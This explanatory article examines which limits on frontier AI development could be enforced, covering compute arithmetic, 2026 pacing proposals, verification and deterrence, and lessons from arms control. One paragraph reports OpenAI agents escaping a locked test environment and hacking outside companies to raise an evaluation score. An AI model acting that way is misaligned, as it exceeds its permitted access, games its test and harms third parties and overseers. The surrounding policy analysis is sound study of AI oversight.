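# Which restrictions on advanced AI could be enforced, and why

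## The rules being proposed and the technology they would limit

Restrictions on advanced artificial intelligence are legal or negotiated limits on how companies and governments build, use and release the most capable AI systems. A few are in force, such as American export controls on AI chips, but most are still proposals. They concern frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and the frontier developers that train those models, nearly all of which are companies. A limit is enforceable to the extent that someone can detect a breach, prove it and penalize it, which depends a good deal on which stage of a model's development the limit applies to.

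### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The largest models have a trillion or more parameters. Developers start with random values, feed the network text and have it predict the next token (a word or part of one). A program then measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many trillions of tokens, the network can write prose and code. Developers do not program these abilities directly, and they often find out what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

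All of this is training, which means making or changing a model by adjusting its parameters. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task.

Both take compute, which can mean either the amount of calculation or the hardware that supplies it. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the network, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations. (Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and then N counts only those.) Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations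 per second, and training software might achieve 40 per cent of that, so the run would occupy 30,000 H100s for about three months. The H100 is ageing, but analysts still use it as a yardstick and measure data centres in H100-equivalents.

Inference takes much less computation than training, at about 2N operations per token. A company with hundreds of millions of users still needs a great deal of computation for it, and uses much the same chips. Training can also include inference, because during reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts.

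Training an advanced AI model produces a file containing its parameters. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. The file can be copied without the data centre needed to make it. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download and run, which is known as releasing open weights.

Besides chips, developers need data, algorithms, researchers and engineers. They gather data from the web, books and code repositories, and increasingly generate it with other models. Algorithms determine how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and they keep improving, so a fixed number of FLOP yields a better model each year. Researchers find these improvements, and engineers keep tens of thousands of chips working together.

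### Agents, and AI that works on AI

An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The software supplies a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. The loop can run for hours, and an agent can start other agents and give them tasks.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic, a leading AI developer, describes how quickly AI models have become able to complete longer software tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a person would take to do it, and gives the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. For Anthropic's models, that length was four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that.

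Some of this work is AI research itself. By May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic also tests how much each new Claude model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company warned against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world gain, since it depends on how much room for improvement the original program had. People still chose which problems to work on.

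Automated AI R&D is AI research and engineering done partly or fully by AI systems. It could lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Anthropic uses the term RSI only for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June that it had not reached that point. Other definitions allow more human involvement. Under any of these definitions, most of the activity happens before a model's public release, during internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model inside the company.

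### Why so few organisations are at the frontier

A run like the one above needs tens of thousands of expensive chips that constantly exchange corrections, so developers put them in one site or a few closely linked ones. Thirty thousand H100s and their cooling draw around 40 megawatts, and the largest campuses are now built to draw power on the scale of a gigawatt. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print their finest features.

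Perhaps a dozen organisations, on a generous count, train AI models at or near the frontier. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies. The number of people involved is also small. LinkedIn listed about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together in July 2026. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes a post in which Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the frontier a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. His count omits the other companies training models at or near the same level.

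### The families of rule

Limits on chips apply earliest, before any training begins. A government decides who may buy, hold or rent advanced chips or the machines that make them. Limits on training runs apply one step later, usually through a compute threshold. Developers are either banned from training above a given number of FLOP or must get permission first.

Two other families of rules concern the work that leads to better models. A limit on self-improvement would allow a developer to use AI systems in its own research only up to some point, or only under stated conditions. A research ban would prohibit anyone from working on certain topics, with or without AI, so it would extend beyond hardware to algorithms and the people who devise them.

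An autonomy limit governs inference by restricting what a system may do without a person's approval, such as firing a weapon, moving money or starting copies of itself.

Capability limits restrict what a model can do, regardless of what went into building it. Some proposals name particular dangerous abilities as "red lines". Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* that developers should have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross such lines. Other proposals target the most capable systems. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, without waiting for another warning. A related proposal would cap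 how fast capabilities may rise.

Rules on release and company duties apply to the developer as an institution. They include requirements to get official approval before selling a model, give outside auditors access, and report to the authorities when something goes wrong. Newer versions extend these duties to models the developer uses internally.

### The calls for limits in 2026

In March 2023, an open letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer paused. In September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly, asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with robust enforcement. In 2026, the developers began asking for a way to check on one another.

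Anthropic's June post asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but did not ask anyone to use it yet. The company committed to helping build systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to jump ahead. If such systems existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause, provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The post acknowledged that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that someone would have to settle what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," Favaro and Clark wrote, and the inputs are general-purpose. They pointed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that states can build verification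 regimes for complex technologies, but such regimes took decades, and they did not think the world had that long.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

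A week later, employees of the leading developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. Their stated reason is that competition puts each company and each country under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter opened with 1,224 signatures, and Simon Willison, a programmer and well-known blogger, later reported 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it.

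According to a rough count quoted by thezvi, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, though senior people were over-represented. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was far too soft and doubted that "security measures" would restrain a self-improving system at all.

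In September, the lawmakers behind three US state laws on frontier AI wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, and urged the labs to work together on it. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay proposing that independent auditors monitor the labs' safety work and that regulators let the labs coordinate on safety standards. Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that a slower pace was needed, but apparently differed on what to do about it. Altman added that by pacing he did not mean stopping.

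On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, the text of which is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and should see that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
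3. UN member states should look into founding an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once AI systems pass certain levels of capability.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison overstates the proposal, which is only that states "explore" such a body. The text is not binding, sets no thresholds and does not call for a slowdown. Twenty-two people signed at the launch, including 18 heads of state or government, and the number of such leaders grew to more than 27 within days. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch.

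Campaigners wanted more. On 24 September a group of organisations published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which welcomed the leaders' call and then asked for the limit that the leaders had left out: restrict recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits on it, and the signatories wanted governments to turn those into one common threshold with independent verification. They also asked for:

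- clear liability, and an independent authority with the power to enforce safety requirements, including for internal deployment;
- auditors who set the scope of their own tests and may publish what they find;
- prompt public reporting of serious incidents, and a capacity for international response that includes shutdown mechanisms.

They urged every government to open negotiations at once on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) made the same demand about self-improvement for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter. It also called for investment in hardware verification technology, which a deal between the United States and China might one day depend on. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, distrusted the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's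 *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global treaty would take years, and that prison terms for executives or fines in the billions under existing law would end the recklessness quickly.

France did sign the next document, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). It lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, as signatories on 9 November. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA, a co-author of the September civil society statement, complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

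Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported two objections to a slowdown. President Trump has rejected any significant slowing because the United States would risk its lead over China, and the investor Michael Burry calls the proposals self-serving because they would hold back the leading companies' competitors. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes the premise and doubts that today's language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down at any time without Washington's permission, and that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

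## What makes a rule enforceable

A rule is enforceable if someone can detect a breach, prove it, and respond in a way that leaves the violator worse off than if it had obeyed. This definition assumes that the violator wants to cheat and will make some effort to hide it. CeSIA's complaint that the Paris declaration lacked teeth is about enforceability, but Sacks's doubt that China would join a global limit is not.

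Verifiability covers only detecting and proving violations, not responding to them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which states in an agreement can assess one another's compliance. Ifft (2014) reviewed nuclear arms control in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* and asked whether anyone can detect illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and what the response should be. He thought the response had probably been the weakest part of past regimes, and cited North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

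A company may comply with an unenforceable rule because it agrees with the rule or because complying requires no sacrifice. Its compliance is then weak evidence of what it would do if the rule began to conflict with its interests.

A rule is politically feasible if governments would adopt it. Harack and colleagues argue that states turn down deals they would otherwise want when they cannot check whether the other side is complying, so better verification makes more agreements possible. But a government that dislikes a limit can also use the difficulty of verifying it as an excuse. According to the preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, arguments about verification often conceal arguments about whether arms control is desirable at all.

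Whether a rule can be enforced is separate from whether it does any good. Satellites could easily check a law requiring every AI data centre to have a white roof, but the law would protect nobody. No inspector could check compliance with a ban on thinking up more efficient training algorithms, though such a ban might matter a great deal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem with serious proposals. Even solid proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations would not show whether that number has much to do with the danger.

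### Five tests

Whether a rule can meet the definition depends mostly on five things:

1. The line between obeying and breaking the rule is clear.
2. A breach leaves evidence that outsiders can get.
3. Outsiders can tell the forbidden activity from permitted activity.
4. Few actors are able to commit a breach.
5. Someone finds the breach in time for a response that costs the violator more than it gains.

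Clear rules take detailed drafting. START I, a treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had 124 definitions by Ifft's count. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026, fits on one page. Its signatories "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments objected in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because no one can ever show that a company broke them. The companies use "will" only to promise to meet regularly. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, critics also complained that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal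 controls" and sets no consequences for a breach.

An accuser without evidence cannot persuade a court or rally other governments, and that evidence has to come from a source the violator does not control. Rules on AI differ greatly in how much evidence a violation would leave. A large training run involves buildings, power lines, chip purchases and a big staff, whereas a new training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) favours checking compute because chips are physical, which makes them much easier to find, count and withhold than data and algorithms.

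Finding the equipment may not show whether anyone is breaking the rule if the equipment also has innocent uses. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of AI chips can likewise switch between permitted research, commercial products and military work. When forbidden and permitted activities look alike from outside, the inspector has to look inside, and closer inspection exposes more unrelated secrets.

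A rule is harder to enforce when more people could break it. A regulator could station an inspector in each of the dozen companies near the frontier, but not in every home with a computer. Publishing a model's weights turns the first situation into the second overnight, because a limit on how people use that model must then bind everyone who has downloaded it.

The classic standard for timely detection is the one the American negotiator Paul Nitze gave the Senate, quoted by Hafemeister (2005) in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. Nitze said the United States should detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Under this standard, a regime can work even if small violations go unnoticed. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations. The Foreign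 Service Journal (2009) emphasized whether remedies could reverse the damage soon enough. For AI, this will sometimes be impossible, because nobody can recall model weights once they have spread.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A rule deters a calculating violator when

p × F > G

where G is what the violator gains by cheating, F is what the penalty costs it, and p is the chance that it ends up paying. Take some invented numbers. If cheating gains 10 and the penalty is 40, the chance of detection must exceed 25 per cent. At 50 per cent the violator expects to lose 20 for the sake of 10, and obeys. At 10 per cent it expects to lose only 4, and cheats. To deter it at that level of detection, the authority would have to raise the penalty above 100.

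Taking back the gain lowers the detection chance needed to deter a violation. If a violator that gets caught loses the 10 it gained and a further 40 from the penalty, a detection chance above 20 per cent is enough. Late detection weakens deterrence. Suppose inspectors are certain to find the breach, but only after the violator has finished its model and grown strong enough to withstand most sanctions. If that reduces its loss from the penalty from 40 to 8, less than the 10 it gains, it cheats even though it knows it will be caught.

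*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does a similar calculation for a data protection law in India, with illustrative figures. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year. Failing to comply risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a loss of reputation worth another billion. At a 15 per cent chance that a data breach occurs and the regulator catches and punishes it, the company's expected loss from not complying is 525 million, about five times the cost of complying. The break-even chance is just under 3 per cent. So the fines are already large enough, and the law is limited by the regulator's capacity to detect breaches.

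The F in the formula should be the penalty a violator expects, which may be well below the one in the statute. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators struggle to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures. Many also have enforcement policies that only require a company that followed official guidance to fix the problem going forward.

Larger breaches can be easier to detect, which helps enforce rules that limit size. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a company that copies a competitor's AI by training on its outputs. The chance of detection rises with the number of tokens copied, and penalties can stop the copying without being enormous if detection is reliable. The penalties also leave users worse off in the model, so a rule that works as designed can still be a bad idea.

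### A state's own companies and a rival state

A government has a great deal of power over companies on its territory. It can subpoena records, send inspectors, question employees under oath and prosecute executives. The US government used some of this power in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6's full rollout and split it into restricted tiers because of the government's findings about the model.

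Rival states have no such power over each other, so they must get consent or spy. An inspected country is sovereign and must agree to every element of an inspection, according to The Foreign Service Journal. Even then, the inspectors see only one place at one moment. Spying needs no consent, but Harack and colleagues consider it of limited use for learning what a rival's computers are calculating. Domestic law can still support a treaty. Ifft recommends that each country criminalize whatever the treaty forbids, partly so that scientists know what is illegal and can report it.

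A rule might ban training runs above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a developer might be tempted by the run described earlier, which took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 30,000 H100s over three months. If the developer is a domestic company, the regulator can demand its chip invoices, power bills and training logs and check that they agree. It can also interview engineers, who would risk prosecution by lying. Three months is long enough to do this and get a court to stop the run before it finishes. The company might split the work among subsidiaries or rent chips abroad, but the regulator would at least know whom to question.

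Now suppose the developer is Chinese and the country checking is the United States. War on the Rocks describes a version of this rule in which both countries must declare any run above a stated size and allow monitoring of it. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what program they are running. The same information could show how fast China can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A government that was following the rule would also want to hide this information, so reluctance to share it is weak evidence of cheating.

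*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such a check might proceed. Inspectors locate the chips and rule out sites that could not support a large run. The remaining sites keep a register of what their chips do, and the inspectors test it, for instance by re-running samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The host must then show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

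That is a demanding standard. If a country has a million H100-equivalents and inspectors account for 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the other 5 per cent is equivalent to 50,000 chips, which could complete the forbidden run in under two months. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread its run across many sites, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small ones, and they judge this kind of verification difficult overall. If inspectors find a breach, no court can stop the run, so the United States would have to impose a penalty itself.

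### Koonin's case against governing development

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks attempts to control the development of more capable AI systems are hopeless. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) does not object to rules on how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, but he says controls on development face three problems.

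He starts with verification. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and rare materials, and even biological weapons leave a few traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. In his view, AI leaves nothing equivalent. The methods are public, anyone can copy a model in seconds, and "a bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory." Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks the same as forecasting the weather.

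His example is well short of the frontier. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 7 per cent of the run discussed above. Even that requires about 2,000 H100s for three months, too many to fit in most bedrooms. Koonin is more convincing when he argues that outsiders cannot tell what a data centre is computing, and Harack and colleagues largely agree. They propose that the two sides cooperate, using monitoring hardware that both have vetted. In 2025 they judged that rules on data-centre computation could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort.

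Others are less sure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially, though whistleblower schemes and staff interviews could start sooner. Some of that research has begun. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by the engineering firm Amodo, the firm is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips, and a startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. Koonin's premise therefore holds for published algorithms and copied weights, but for large training runs he has described an engineering problem that people may solve. Martin and Kelly go too far in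 the other direction in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) when they say that limits on frontier development and deployment can be verifiable and open to independent audit, because that depends heavily on the limit.

The second problem Koonin raises is self-interest. He argues that states comply with agreements only when doing so demands little of them, and he points to decades of climate agreements whose results fell far short of their promises. Agreements on AI should fare worse, since a country that holds back gives up military strength as well as money. Democracies would comply in full view, while compliance would be "optional" for authoritarian states.

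That asymmetry depends partly on how hard it is to verify compliance, and it shrinks if checks improve. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that the two countries will stay suspicious, and wants cheating to be detectable and punished severely enough that obeying is rational. Neither country benefits from losing control of its AI systems, so Wagman would have them agree in advance on warning signs that trigger a slowdown. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and thinks Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Koonin's own account of history gives this approach some support, since he grants that nuclear non-proliferation worked where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states.

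These measures fail if the gain from cheating is large enough. War on the Rocks concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If a lead in frontier AI brings lasting dominance, the gain from cheating may exceed any penalty a rival could impose, and the leader has little reason to accept monitoring. If leads are short-lived, both sides gain from knowing what the other is doing. Nobody has settled how long a lead would last, and most of the disagreement over Koonin's second problem stems from that question.

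The third problem is that AI is useful. A country can give up nuclear weapons without losing cancer diagnoses or crop yields, but doctors, farmers and software developers would oppose any government that tried to keep limits on AI in place. One reply is to narrow the rule. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), would restrict only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and would let existing AI spread as fast as before or faster. A hospital could then keep using the models it has, though it would wait longer for better ones.

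Koonin responds to the objection that AI is unpopular by arguing that people object to how others use it, not to America staying at the frontier. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, which fits poorly with that claim. It is harder to guess whether they would still say so after several years of forgone benefits.

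Koonin also doubts that governments can supervise AI companies the way they supervise banks. He argues that banks have to accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI lab could move abroad or publish its models. The threat to publish is serious, but moving is harder than he allows, since a frontier developer would have to take its staff and find tens of thousands of chips in a country where the United States allows them to be exported.

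Koonin does want American developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to read in confidence. Internationally, he would settle for narrow agreements that are easier to verify, including a ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The weapons ban is an odd choice, because Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of work, partly because armed forces are so reluctant to let anyone examine their weapons. They rank rules on the data centres that Koonin regards as beyond control as easier to verify.

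## Which arms control limits could be checked, and which could not

Between the 1920s and the 1990s, rival governments agreed to limit battleships, missiles, nuclear material, biological weapons and poison gas. Spies, satellites or inspectors could check some of these limits well enough for governments to rely on them. The ban on biological weapons had no checks, and the Soviet Union broke it for nearly twenty years. How well a limit worked depended more on whether the treaty restricted something outsiders could count than on how dangerous the weapon was.

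### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could keep 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches.

The treaty had no inspectors. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that navies relied on spies and newspapers, because a battleship takes years to build and usually sits in an open dock. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long. It accepted that small excesses in tonnage would go unnoticed, but thought they would not matter much.

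Several navies used that margin. Japan and Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit for that class. Germany, under a separate agreement with Britain, declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons and built it to nearly 42,000. The system ended because Japan withdrew openly, not because of secret cheating. Japan gave notice in 1934 and built without treaty limits after 1936. Until then, the treaties had held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though the same powers kept competing in other arms.

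### Missiles

SALT I, the 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. The United States had 1,054 silos on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, and the agreement also covered launch tubes on submarines. The negotiators limited silos rather than missiles because satellites could photograph a silo but could not count missiles in a warehouse. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the Soviets had refused inspections for fear of espionage, so satellites and other national technical means were the only agreed way to check.

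Both countries kept to the freeze on new missile silos, but they still added thousands of warheads by fitting several to each missile. A cap on AI chips could fail in the same way if developers learn to get more capability out of each chip.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these were carried on trucks that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. Inspectors watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles, and about 30 American monitors lived outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk to check what left it. The factory also made a permitted missile whose first stage was identical to the banned SS-20's. American engineers therefore built an X-ray scanner that measured a missile's second stage inside its canister and revealed little else.

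START I and its successor, New START, required each side to declare where it kept its long-range missiles and bombers. The other side could inspect a fixed number of sites each year. Baker points out that detailed declarations are useful even when they are false. If Russia reports a figure for each missile base, an inspector may be able to catch a lie by visiting just one of them. With only a national total, the inspector would have to know about most of the bases.

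Baker counts only one accusation of serious, secret cheating under INF and the two START treaties. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, and American intelligence seems to have detected the missile without them. Russia kept the missile even after it was detected, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia also suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences recounts in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START expired in February 2026.

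### Uranium and plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets countries without nuclear weapons run nuclear power stations as long as they don't build bombs. The same enrichment plant can serve both purposes, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of the material. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly what a state needs for one bomb:

- 8 kilograms of plutonium;
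- 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium;
- 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium;
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

Plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors check them, typically every one, three or twelve months. The interval is supposed to be shorter than the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Baker reports that critics consider both the intervals and the official estimate of how much material a bomb requires too generous. They say a bomb might take between an eighth and a half of the official quantity, and that enrichment is much faster now than when the agency chose its intervals.

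Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they take random samples. If a state has skimmed material from 5 per cent of its containers, the chance that *n* randomly chosen containers are all untouched is about 0.95ⁿ. With 45 careful measurements, that chance is just below 10 per cent, even if the state has many thousands of containers. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

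IAEA inspections have worked well at the sites that states declare. Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under full safeguards. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the IAEA missed them because the original agreements gave it almost no power to look beyond declared sites. After inspectors learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb, governments drew up the Additional Protocol. It lets inspectors visit nearly any location in a country and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material, though they still rely on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

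No country is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under the IAEA's Additional Protocol. That record is good, but the protocol has had very few tests, since only Iran is thought to have pursued a weapon under it. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three Iranian sites. Because the protocol is voluntary, the states most likely to cheat may also decline to sign it.

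### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Compliance is hard to check because a single vial is enough to start a production run, and states may work with lethal pathogens to make vaccines. The treaty sets no quantity limits and has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

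The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only when insiders began to defect in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Even then the United States did not press for routine inspections, largely to protect its own biodefence work, and in 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have introduced them.

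The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stockpiles in tonnes. International inspectors watch the destruction and visit chemical plants that handle listed substances. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

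No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, despite evidence of serious violations. Syria joined in 2013, gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and used sarin again in 2017. Investigators established this from samples and witnesses after the attacks, and the other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. A challenge inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the government that requested it, and naming the right building can expose whoever supplied the tip. The IAEA's visits under the Additional Protocol are politically easier to arrange because no government has to publicly accuse another first. Any AI treaty that relies on inspecting suspicious sites would do better to make such visits routine.

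### When inspections reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states so seldom agree to arms limits that would save both sides money. They think fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, since a state could let inspectors in to prove it was complying. But inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, which might help their government win a war.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while another monitors it. If one ignores a small discount for delay, the first state obeys when

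(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that monitors detect the attempt, S is the most that the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from new weapons, and k is the cost of trying to build them. Take some invented numbers: λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1. The right-hand side is then 7, and monitors need at least a 63 per cent chance of detection.

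That is the minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. The two sides can agree if the maximum is 80 per cent, but not if it is 50 per cent, even though both would be better off with a deal.

In the interwar negotiations, spies could check limits on battleships, so no country had to open its dockyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription could quickly turn mechanics into an air force. British ministers feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and convince France that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless, and the talks on air and land forces failed.

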